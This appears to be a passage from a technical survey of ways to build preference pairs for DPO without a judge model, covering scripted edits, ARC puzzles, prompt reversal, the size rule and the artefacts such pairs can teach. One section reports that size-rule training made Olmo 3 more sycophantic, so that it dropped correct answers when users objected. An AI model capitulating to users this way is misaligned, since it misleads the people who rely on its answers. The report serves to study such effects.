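Making private variables public is less dangerous than it sounds, so the rejected contract may be just as good as the chosen one. According to the Solidity documentation, marking a variable private only stops other contracts from reading or changing it, and the value remains visible to everyone outside the blockchain. Making it public adds a function for reading the value but none for changing it.

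When an edit produces a pair that prefers `transfer()` to `send()`, the chosen response is out of date. Solidity (2025), the project that develops the language, started to issue deprecation warnings for both functions and plans to remove them in version 0.9.0. A policy trained on this pair learns to choose the better of two functions that developers should no longer use. An edit negative can't teach the policy anything better than the original response, which may be outdated if it comes from old example code.

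A judge that ranks samples will also mislabel some pairs, but its mistakes may partly cancel out if they favor different things. A script makes the same change every time. If it changes `calldata` to `memory` in hundreds of contracts, the policy learns a consistent preference for `calldata`, whether or not anyone intended it. This preference is harmless and saves a little money.

Compiling the edited contracts would remove some of the bad pairs. In *Mutation testing of smart contracts at scale* (2019), a tool called ContractMut compiled every edited contract and discarded those that failed to compile, duplicated another edit or were detectably equivalent to the original. Contracts are usually small, so failed compilations wasted little time. These checks wouldn't catch a private variable made public, because that edit changes the compiled program. Somebody has to decide beforehand which edits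 like that one do harm.

### Puzzles with a single correct answer

When a task has only one right answer, any edit that changes that answer makes it wrong. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), for example, each puzzle shows a few coloured input grids with their output grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. The answer counts only if every cell matches the correct output. Some edits leave the correct grid unchanged, such as removing small objects from a grid that has none, but comparing the grids before and after the edit catches these cases.

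Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, made rejected grids in several ways. The simplest was to apply one of 28 fixed transformations to the correct grid:

- 16 shift the whole picture in one of eight directions, by 10% or 30%
- seven alter the shapes of objects, for example by thinning them, thickening them or filling their holes
- three simplify the grid in blocks or remove small objects
- two scatter local errors, by adding noise to 5% of the grid or swapping 10% of the cells on object boundaries with their neighbours

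A more elaborate method changes the rule behind the puzzle. For the original ARC training puzzles, researchers have written short programs that turn any input into the correct output. Yang and colleagues identified code patterns that recur across these programs and defined a rewrite for each that reverses its meaning. For example, a program that keeps the largest object might be rewritten to keep the smallest. They selected the patterns one at a time, always adding the one that covered the most remaining puzzles. Running the original and rewritten programs on the same input gives the chosen and rejected grids, respectively.

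They also had GPT-5.4, a large commercial model, edit the programs one puzzle at a time. They told it to keep the program's structure, find its core rule and replace that rule with its opposite. If there was no clear opposite, it was to make the smallest edit that changed the program's behaviour. This is instructed corruption, but it needs unusually few edits because an edited program can run on any number of inputs. Editing at most 400 programs was enough for 4,000 preference pairs.

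The two program-based methods need a generator and a solution program for each puzzle, which were available only for the original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. On the other five benchmarks, all the rejected grids came from the fixed transformations.

### How large the gains were

Yang and colleagues trained three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Minitron-8B and Qwen3-4B) that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on such puzzles. Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, DPO raised accuracy by an average of 2.48 percentage points. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original benchmark, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 30.8% to 33.1%.

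The average overstates the gain a developer can expect, because each of the 18 figures is the best result from several kinds of edit, chosen after testing, and a developer has to choose an edit before seeing the test results. The best edit also varied. Llama-3.2-3B's gain on ARC-AGI-1 came from scattered local errors, Minitron-8B's from inverted programs, and Qwen3-4B's gain on ARC-AGI-2 from shifted grids. The table shows the gains from each family of transformations on the five benchmarks where all four families apply.

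| Edits used | Average gain over 15 combinations, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Local errors | 1.66 |
| Shifts | 1.78 |
| Block edits | 1.83 |
| Changes to object shapes | 2.04 |
| Best result for each combination | 2.61 |

Choosing afterwards therefore raises the result by about 0.6 points for the best single family and by nearly one point for the worst.

One benchmark, ARCcommunity, also has a disproportionate effect on the average gain. On this set of puzzles by enthusiasts, the best results were 4.3 to 8.7 points higher than before DPO. Judging by the reported gains in points and in puzzles solved, the test set contains only about 23 puzzles, so a gain of 8.7 points means two more correct answers. Without ARCcommunity, the average of the best gains falls from 2.48 to 1.68 points.

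Training on three kinds of edit lowered Minitron-8B's score on ARC-AGI-2, by 0.55 points for block edits, 0.69 for local errors and 0.83 for shifts. Only edits that changed the shapes of objects raised it, by 0.42 points. The three losses were the only ones among the 66 results for the fixed transformations, and 61 of the 66 were gains. That consistency is better evidence that the edits help than the size of any single gain.

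The edits by GPT-5.4 showed a strange pattern as the number of edited programs grew:

| Model, accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 | Before DPO | 100 programs | 200 programs | 400 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.38% | 60.12% | 59.13% | 59.62% |
| Minitron-8B | 71.25% | 71.88% | 71.38% | 72.00% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.25% | 97.00% | 96.50% | 97.00% |

All three models did worse with 200 edited programs than with 100, and Llama-3.2-3B fell below its starting point. The benchmark has 400 puzzles, so the dips amount to between two and four puzzles each and could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues instead blame repetition. GPT-5.4 tended to fall back on a few kinds of edit, such as extracting an outline or a bounding box, and they argue that these dominate a small dataset and become diluted in a larger one. This explanation doesn't fit the results well, because if small datasets suffer most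 from repetition, 100 programs should have done worse than 200. Repetition is still a real danger with any rule, and *When Hard Negatives Hurt* uses several ways of breaking each requirement to avoid it.

The edits that took more effort to make weren't clearly better either. On ARC-AGI-1, Llama-3.2-3B did best with scattered local errors (61.5%), ahead of inverted programs (60.25%) and GPT-5.4's edits (60.12% at most). For Qwen3-4B, changes to object shapes and GPT-5.4's edits tied at 97%. In RAPO-Sol, by contrast, the results depended almost entirely on the choice of edit. One possible reason for the difference is that every changed ARC grid is a wrong answer, so even a crude edit produces a correctly labelled pair.

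Most of the improvement depended on the system around the model. The headline figures come from a pipeline that trains further on each test puzzle's examples, produces many candidate answers, searches among them and picks the one the model scores highest. Without these additions, DPO raised Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-AGI-1 only from 12.37% to 12.62%, and Qwen3-4B stayed at 23.5%, so a developer who wants a model to answer directly can expect less benefit. Within the pipeline, about half of the additional puzzles were solved because the model produced a correct candidate that had been missing before, and half because it picked a correct candidate that the earlier model had passed over. It makes sense that DPO would help with picking, since it trains the model on the same kind of choice.

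Yang and colleagues also list scores for large commercial models and for systems built specially for ARC, but only the comparison with the versions before DPO helps show the value of the preference pairs. They had no sampled-and-ranked baseline, and no control given the same amount of extra training on correct answers alone. The fine-tuned models make plenty of mistakes, which could have been found without a judge by checking their outputs against the correct answers. Training on pairs made from those mistakes would have shown whether invented errors are as useful as real ones.

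### Editing the prompt instead of the response

Requests with many conditions cause a different problem. When a system prompt asks an assistant to stay under 200 words, use a metaphor, avoid slang and end with a question, two sampled responses will often satisfy different conditions. If the developer marks the response that satisfies more of them as chosen, DPO also rewards that response's mistakes.

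*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) edits the prompt and leaves both responses unchanged. Suppose the prompt has six constraints, A to F. The chosen response satisfies A, B, C and D, and the rejected one satisfies D, E and F. A language model rewrites E and F into their opposites, so that "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The chosen response now satisfies all six constraints, and the rejected one satisfies only D, because it obeyed the original E and F. The chosen response is therefore at least as good on every constraint.

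Either response can play the chosen role if the prompt changes to suit it, so each couple of responses yields two preference pairs. The loss is also slightly different from ordinary DPO. If $x'$ is the edited prompt and $g$ is the number of constraints on which the two responses differ, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(x',y_w) - \rho_\theta(x',y_l)] - \gamma g\big)$$

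with $\gamma = 0.05$ in the main experiments. Pairs that differ on more constraints have to reach a wider margin before the loss falls to the same level. When $g = 5$, a pair starts with a weight of 0.56 in the gradient instead of 0.5.

This method still requires sampling and judging. Huang and colleagues sample five responses for each turn of a conversation and have GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, check every response against every constraint. But they don't need to find a response that satisfies all the constraints. With five samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best response did so in 59% of cases when there were fewer than five constraints, but in only 23% when there were five or more. Having GPT-4o-mini revise the best response raised the second figure to only 28%.

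Reversing the failed constraints raises both figures to 100% only if every reversal is correct. Huang and colleagues checked 500 reversals by hand and judged 85.2% perfect and another 4% acceptable. A further 8.4% were wrong, and 2.4% involved constraints with no opposite, such as "the target audience is high school girls". A typical mistake was to turn "end with an exclamation mark" into "end with a period", because a reply that ends in a question mark fails both. If errors are independent, the chance that all of a prompt's reversals are at least acceptable is about 80% with two reversed constraints and about 56% with five.

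This is the only study discussed here with a proper sampled-and-ranked baseline, because ordinary DPO used the same sampling and the same judge. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score on SysBench, a test of how well models follow system prompts, was 62.5 after ordinary DPO and 67.1 with reversed constraints. On Multi-IF, a test of following instructions over several turns, the scores were 66.7 and 69.2. Simple programs can check the constraints in Multi-IF, so this smaller gain doesn't depend on a judge model's scoring. The advantage on SysBench was 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-70B but only 1.1 for Qwen-2.5-72B.

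Two checks suggest that the reversal itself helps. The reversed method had produced 20,000 pairs against 5,000 for ordinary DPO, so Huang and colleagues also compared the two with equal numbers. With 5,000 pairs each, the reversed method averaged 66.2 on SysBench and ordinary DPO averaged 62.5. Ordinary DPO still scored 62.5 when they sampled enough responses to give it 20,000 pairs. The reversed method scored 65.5 with $\gamma$ set to zero, which removes the change to the loss, so about 2.9 of the 4.6 points came from the edited prompts. A developer who already samples and ranks responses can apparently get more from them by also editing the prompts, which takes little extra work.

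### Damaging the reasoning but keeping the answer

In the ARC pairs, the rejected response is wrong because its answer is wrong. Other faults have nothing to do with the answer, and a pair meant to teach a model to avoid one of them shouldn't also differ in correctness. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) studied one such fault in *From Proof to Program*. Models that can run Python while solving mathematics problems tend to use a calculation where they should give an argument. Asked to find every set of six consecutive positive integers with a certain property, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a script, found three sets and took this as strong evidence that there were no others. Its answer was right, but its solution contained no proof.

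They collected 1,679 competition problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient, and used 1,000 of them for testing. To get the chosen solutions, they told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the answer mathematically. To make the rejected ones, they had the same model rewrite part of each chosen solution:

1. Find the passages of text that directly follow a block of code, and select the two longest.
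2. Have the model rewrite one passage so that it relies too heavily on the code's output and skips some of the reasoning. The code, its output and the rest of the solution stay as they were.
3. Produce two versions of each rewritten passage.
4. Keep only the versions that preserve all the intermediate and final results.

Each chosen solution can yield up to four rejected ones. Both solutions in every training pair reach the correct answer, so the pairs contrast the reasoning and give DPO no information about which answer is right. The dataset must have been small, since only about 610 problems were available for training and GPT-4.1 with this prompt solved just 25% of the test problems. If the training problems were equally hard, roughly 150 of them had a correct solution to edit, which gives at most about 600 pairs.

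The table below shows the results on the test problems. "Missing steps" is the share of the reference solution's steps that the model's solution lacks. For the next column, GPT-5 compared each solution with the original model's and picked the one with fewer reasoning errors. For the last column, a separate model checked each solution step by step.

| GPT-4.1 with code | Correct answers | Missing steps | Preferred to the original | Step-by-step score |
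|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
| With the "only hints" instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| After DPO | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

DPO made the reasoning more complete, and GPT-5 preferred the result. Correct answers rose by six out of 1,000 problems, well within chance. The step-by-step score fell, so the solutions included more of the necessary steps, but the steps were no more reliable. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that DPO changed the model's behaviour more than its ability, which is about what one would expect when both answers in each pair are correct.

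The rewriting instructions suggested stock phrases, such as "the computation suggests", so a policy could lower its loss by avoiding these phrases without reasoning any better. The drop in missing steps is some evidence that the policy did more than that, because avoiding the phrases wouldn't fill in missing steps.

It is harder to tell how much the rejected solutions contributed. The chosen solutions came from a prompt that already improved the reasoning a little, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to behave as if that prompt were always there. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone would have separated the two effects, but Fatahi Bayat and colleagues didn't report such a test. They also didn't include a sampled-and-ranked baseline, although they were already using GPT-5 to compare solutions for the evaluation and could have used it to rank several samples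 per problem for training.

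## Ranking by which model wrote the response

To make an edit negative, a developer needs a good response and must know which changes would make it significantly worse. This is feasible for contracts and grid puzzles, but it is hard to know which line to delete from travel advice. The size rule avoids this problem by always preferring the larger model's response. Neither response has to be good, as long as the larger model is better on average, which a developer can check once from benchmark scores.

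### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues call the idea behind the rule the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" means a difference in quality. Let $\mu(x,y)$ stand for the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, however the developer defines it. According to the hypothesis, there are natural preference pairs with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$ that meet two conditions:

- The chosen response is no better than what the policy can already write, so supervised fine-tuning on it doesn't help and may do harm.
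- Preference training on the pair still improves the policy, beyond the quality of the chosen response.

The experiment with bold headings met both conditions, but the number of headings is a poor measure of general quality. For a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a popular set of judged preference pairs, removed every response from a model ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public leaderboard, and trained that model on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5.

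A judge had still ordered those pairs. Another experiment ordered pairs by model size alone, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The chosen responses were therefore no better than what the policy could already write. DPO on 50,000 such pairs raised the average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while DPO with the order reversed lowered it to 63.2. Fine-tuning on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain could be chance, but the 1.1-point difference between the two orders is better evidence, since both runs used the same texts.

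### Matching Tülu 3 without a judge

Geng and colleagues tested this at full scale by replacing Tülu 3's preference data. They kept its prompts and started from the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not DPO. Their main recipe took the chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. It used about 6% of the original generation compute and no GPT-4o scoring. The chosen responses were clearly worse than Tülu 3's, averaging 3.98 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, against 4.44 for the originals.

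The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following. The middle columns give the scores of the models that wrote the responses.

| Preference data | Chosen model | Rejected model | Tülu-3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
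| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various strong models | Various | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the original data is too small to count as an improvement, but the cheaper data is attractive even if it only matches the original. The two datasets also had similar effects on individual benchmarks. Both raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 31.2 to 42.6, and both slightly lowered the score on HumanEval, a coding test.

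However, 63.4 is the best result of three attempts. A developer who had picked the Llama pair would have finished 1.9 points behind the Tülu 3 data. They could not have foreseen this from the models' own scores, because the Llama models are 16.8 points apart and the two Qwen models only 11.7. The winning pair also worked on a different policy, raising OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original judged data.

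### How often the larger model is really better

When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the responses in each pair of their best dataset, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time. If GPT-4o was always right and every pair had an equal effect on training, the 19.5% of pairs in the wrong order would cancel out another 19.5%, leaving about 61% of the effect that perfect labels would have. Training would still move the model in the right direction, and a longer run or a higher learning rate could make up for the weaker effect.

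Correcting the labels brought no overall benefit. When Geng and colleagues reordered the pairs to match GPT-4o's preferences and retrained, the average score was 62.9, compared with 63.4 under the size rule. GPT-4o's labels did raise the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 57.7 to 62.4. Larger models may repeat some misconceptions more fluently, which would make size a poor guide to truthfulness.

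Agreement with a judge is also weaker evidence for the size rule than agreement with an answer key. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked the rule against answer keys for seven pairs of models. Exactly one of the two answers was correct in only 18% to 24% of cases. In those cases, the larger model gave the correct answer about 66% of the time on grade-school mathematics and 84% to 89% on questions that required searching for information. The answer key can't rank the remaining pairs of responses, though one response may still contain better reasoning than the other.

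Even with labels this noisy, all seven model pairs improved both of the stronger models that Sun and colleagues trained, though the gains varied widely. On four reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 72.5 to 73.3 with responses from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, and to 77.2 with responses from two small DeepSeek-R1 models. For the search tasks, Sun and colleagues switched from DPO to a method that adds supervised fine-tuning, because DPO had cut the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%.

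The rule failed with two other model families. With ZeroSearch, whose models learn to search by practising on a simulated search engine, preferring the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to the 3-billion-parameter model's lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a hard question set by 1.3 points. The rule failed similarly with SSRL, whose models train by self-play. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models practised on tasks of different difficulty and so learned different habits. If so, the rule needs two models that differ mainly in ability, and models from the same family may differ in other ways too.

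### How large the difference has to be

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 possible pairs. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each pair. To measure the difference in quality, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on the five-point scale.

The policy's benchmark average rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. Both datasets had gaps above that level, which helps to explain why they tied.

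The quality of the chosen responses mattered much less, provided that they were not far worse than the policy's own. Pairs with Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the chosen model did worse than their gap would predict, probably because that model is more than 11 points weaker than the policy. Once the chosen model was about as good as the policy, using a larger one added little. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and it helped more as that model grew. Yet DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model beat fine-tuning on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one. This comparison is a little unfair to fine-tuning, because the policy had already been fine-tuned on responses from strong models.

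Two of the 21 pairs made the policy worse than it was before DPO. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than anything the policy writes, because DPO then makes good behaviour less likely. Using the best available models for both responses therefore costs more and can make the policy worse.

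### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove that the idea works in a much simpler setting, a linear classifier. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution. An unknown ideal vector $\theta^*$ determines the correct label, which is 1 if the inner product $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Every model is also a vector and assigns labels in the same way.

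The alignment $\alpha$ of a model is the cosine of the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. The model's accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, so an alignment of 1 gives perfect accuracy and an alignment of 0 gives 50%, the same as guessing.

Two teachers label each input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's. Let $\alpha_c$ be the alignment of the teacher whose labels are chosen, $\alpha_r$ that of the other teacher, and $\alpha_0$ that of the student. When the teachers agree, the two halves of the update cancel and the student learns nothing. Averaged over all inputs, each update moves the student in the direction

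$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r$$

where both teachers' vectors have length 1. The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has size $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, even if both are poor. The rest of $v$, written $e_v$ here, comes from the teachers' errors. The student's vector, scaled to length 1, has an error part too, $e_0$. A small step along $v$ improves the student if

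$$\alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_v \rangle < (1 - \alpha_0^2)(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)$$

The right-hand side is the useful signal, and the inner product on the left is the spurious overlap between the two error parts. A positive overlap means the update reinforces mistakes the student already makes, and a negative overlap means the teachers' errors happen to correct some of the student's.

Suppose the teachers have alignments of 0.5 and 0.3 and the student has 0.8. These correspond to accuracies of about 67%, 60% and 80%, so the student is well ahead of both teachers. The useful signal is $(0.5 - 0.3)(1 - 0.64) = 0.072$. The condition requires $0.8 \times \text{overlap} < 0.072$, so the overlap must stay below 0.09.

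The overlap usually stays within that margin when the space has many dimensions, because unrelated errors are then nearly perpendicular. It could reach about 1.09 if all the errors lined up in the worst way, but if the teachers' errors point in random directions, the overlap in this example averages zero with a standard deviation of about $0.77/\sqrt{d}$. With 100 dimensions, it stays below 0.09 for about 88% of teacher pairs, and with 1,000 dimensions for nearly all of them. Geng and colleagues give a more cautious guarantee for a similar case. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs will help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

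The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be small. In the example, if all the errors are unrelated, stopping at the ideal moment raises the student's accuracy only from 79.5% to 79.6%. Training for too long lowers accuracy toward about 55%, because the student's vector eventually points along $v$, which is only that accurate. Errors shared by the two teachers would help, because they cancel when one teacher's vector is subtracted from the other's. If the teachers' error parts had a cosine of 0.9 with each other and were still unrelated to the student's, the best possible gain would be about 0.9 percentage points. This is one argument for taking both teachers from the same model family.

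The simplified model leaves out much of what happens in DPO. Its loss has no reference model or logistic function, so a pair's weight does not fall as the student learns it. Each response is a single label, with no length, style or wording. The theorem predicts that the gain will keep growing with the gap between the teachers, but in the experiments the gain levels off. Because the useful signal depends only on the difference between the teachers, the model does not account for the damage that Geng and colleagues attribute to pairs in which both responses are too good.

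The least realistic assumption is that the teachers' errors are random. Language models learn from much of the same web text, so the teachers and the student may well share mistakes. Even a modest systematic overlap in their errors would break the condition, and adding dimensions would not fix this.

### How Olmo 3 used the rule

The most prominent use of the size rule so far is in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report, describes how the developers built preference pairs for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They had already fine-tuned these models on many reasoning traces, and further fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3 32B made performance worse. The same traces became useful again when paired with much poorer ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The 200,000 prompts covered mathematics, code, science, safety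 and general chat.

The developers said they did not use a judge because the usual pipeline needs a varied pool of models to produce responses worth comparing, and few open models at the time wrote out their reasoning. DPO on the size-rule pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 69.6 to 74.6 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its score fell from 94.4 to 92.4 on MATH and from 77.9 to 75.9 on IFEval, which tests precise instruction following.

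Like the recipe of Geng and colleagues, this one takes little computation to label responses, but it takes much more than theirs to generate them. The model that writes the chosen responses has more than four times as many parameters as the smaller of the two policies, and generating a token with both Qwen3 models takes roughly seven times as much computation as with the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter pair. Olmo 3 is therefore good evidence for ordering responses by model size, but not for the claim that weak models are enough.

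For the instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, many other models could supply responses. The developers therefore added judged pairs, hoping for a different kind of signal and better behaviour in ordinary conversation. Their first attempt used GPT-4.1 as the judge and an up-to-date pool of models, but it did no better than their previous generation's preference data. They thought the pool was too good, since two excellent responses offer little contrast. They then included responses from weak models for every prompt and used the worst response as the rejected one. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter development version.

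| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | MATH | IFEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 47.7 |
| Judged pairs, first attempt | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 51.2 |
| Judged pairs, with more contrast | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| Size rule | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 |
| Size rule and judged pairs | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 66.9 |

On average, the size rule alone matched the improved judge. Size-rule pairs were much better for mathematics, but judged pairs did less harm to instruction following. Combining the two kinds of pairs raised the average score 2.8 points above that of the size rule alone. Most of that gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where the combination scored at least 13 points higher than either source. On the other eight benchmarks, it beat the size rule by an average of only 1.0 point.

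In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one with the size rule, and at least 538 tokens longer with the judge. To keep the model from becoming long-winded, the developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. They also found that more data could hurt. With size-rule pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and a test of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores were still rising.

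The pairs also had the unintended effect of making the model more sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 instruct model, DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. Training on the size-rule pairs alone raised it to 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs lowered it to 0.6%. Training on the judged pairs alone caused less than half of the full rise.

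The data contained no examples of the model giving in like this. But Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the size rule always prefers the larger model, even when its habits are worse. Blank and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data directly on the Tülu 3 prompts. The original judged data had slightly lowered the rate of giving in, while new responses from the same two Qwen3 models more than doubled it. None of the benchmarks in the table above would have revealed the problem.

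Other developers have adopted the rule. *TurnWise* (2026) applies it to conversations with several turns, using the Qwen3 pair and also preferring GPT-4.1's responses to those of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Training it on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs at first reduced its accuracy. The developers got good results after they switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks. The same recipe hadn't reduced accuracy in an ordinary model, so good pairs don't guarantee good results with every architecture.

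### Which differences matter for reasoning

A larger model's solutions may be more often correct, better organised or just longer, and the size rule doesn't separate these differences. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated which differences improve a reasoning model. They distinguish the gap in ability between two models from the difference in quality within a single pair. Their policy was Nemotron-8B, which already reasons well, and the full training set had 16,500 mathematics problems.

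They first compared the size rule with pairs checked against the correct answers. DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, wrote both solutions in each checked pair, and only the chosen one was correct. In the size-rule pairs, s1-7B wrote the chosen solutions and s1-3B the rejected ones, and neither was checked. DPO improved the policy by a similar amount with either dataset. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions helped when they came from DeepSeek-R1 and hurt when they came from s1-7B, as the delta learning hypothesis predicts.

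Next, they kept s1-3B as the rejected model and used progressively stronger chosen models, up to Nemotron-49B. The policy's mathematics scores barely changed, but its science and programming scores kept rising, although all the training problems were mathematical. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on several aspects of reasoning. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions in step coherence (how well each step follows from the one before) widened from 0.96 to 2.08. Geng and colleagues had found that the average score over many benchmarks plateaued at a gap of 0.55, but the two scales measure different things. A few of those benchmarks could also have kept improving after the average levelled off.

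Lee and colleagues used Nemotron-4B's solutions to the same 3,500 problems to build four kinds of preference pair: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. All four, even incorrect over correct, raised the policy's mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correct over incorrect raised it most.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. This explains why two correct solutions can make a useful pair, but it doesn't explain the reversed pairs well, because when one model writes both solutions, the incorrect one is unlikely to contain the better reasoning. Some of the gain may come from running DPO on solutions to such problems, regardless of which solution is preferred. Training on randomly ordered pairs would show how much of the gain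 comes from this.

They also tested whether a few good pairs could replace many. From the 16,500 pairs with s1-32B's response ranked above s1-3B's, they selected those with the largest difference in each aspect of reasoning. The best 5,000 gave about the same results as the full set, coming within 0.65 points of its 60% accuracy on hard mathematics problems. Step coherence was the most reliable basis for selection, so a developer who can check only one aspect should probably start with that.

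This selection shortens training but brings back the judging that the size rule was meant to avoid. The judge rated every solution five times, or 165,000 ratings for the full set. Training on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs might also do nearly as well, in which case the judge would add little.

The results so far suggest that ordering responses by model size can replace a judge for many purposes. But Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) dispute the general claim in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They found that pairs from two fixed models consistently gave worse results than judged pairs from a varied pool.

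## How a constructed pair can teach the wrong feature

Curci and colleagues attribute the poor results of their two-model pairs to artefacts, features that predict which response is chosen but aren't part of the intended preference. For example, the larger model might habitually write "Answer:" when the smaller one doesn't. Their argument is about pairs of models, but it applies at least as strongly to scripted edits, which make the same few kinds of change throughout a dataset. A similar problem occurred earlier in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers used giveaway words such as "not" so frequently when writing false statements that classifiers could often guess the label without seeing the first sentence.

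### Measuring an artefact

Take a feature $f$ that a response either has ($f = 1$) or lacks ($f = 0$). Suppose someone has to guess which response in a pair is the chosen one and can see nothing except $f$. They pick the response that has the feature, and toss a coin if both have it or neither does. Their success rate is the measure that Curci and colleagues use:

$$\text{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_w) > f(y_l)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(y_w) = f(y_l)\big)$$

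A value of 1/2 means that the feature gives no information about which response was chosen, and a value of 1 means that it identifies the chosen response in every pair. A value below 1/2 means that the feature marks the rejected response, so the guesser does better by picking the response without it. Curci and colleagues always report the value for the better of these two strategies.

The measure depends only on how often the feature appears among the chosen and rejected responses. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has it, $b$ the share in which only the rejected response has it, and $c$ the share in which both do. The two responses match in the remaining $1 - a - b$ of pairs, so

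$$\text{Acc}_f = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

The feature appears in a share $p_w = a + c$ of chosen responses and $p_l = b + c$ of rejected ones. Subtracting one from the other removes $c$ and leaves $a - b$. With the better of the two strategies,

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_w - p_l|$$

Curci and colleagues prove this formula assuming the two responses are independent. The derivation above doesn't need that assumption, because $c$ drops out whatever its size. The formula therefore also covers edit negatives, which copy most of the chosen response.

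Suppose a certain comment appears in 10% of chosen responses and 60% of rejected ones. If the responses are independent, only the rejected one has the comment in 54% of pairs, only the chosen one has it in 4%, and the two match in 42%. Picking the response without the comment, and guessing at random when the two match, is right in 54% + 21% = 75% of pairs. If the rejected responses are instead edited copies of the chosen ones that keep every comment, only the rejected response has the comment in 50% of pairs, and the two match in the other 50%. The same rule is then right in 50% + 25% = 75% of pairs.

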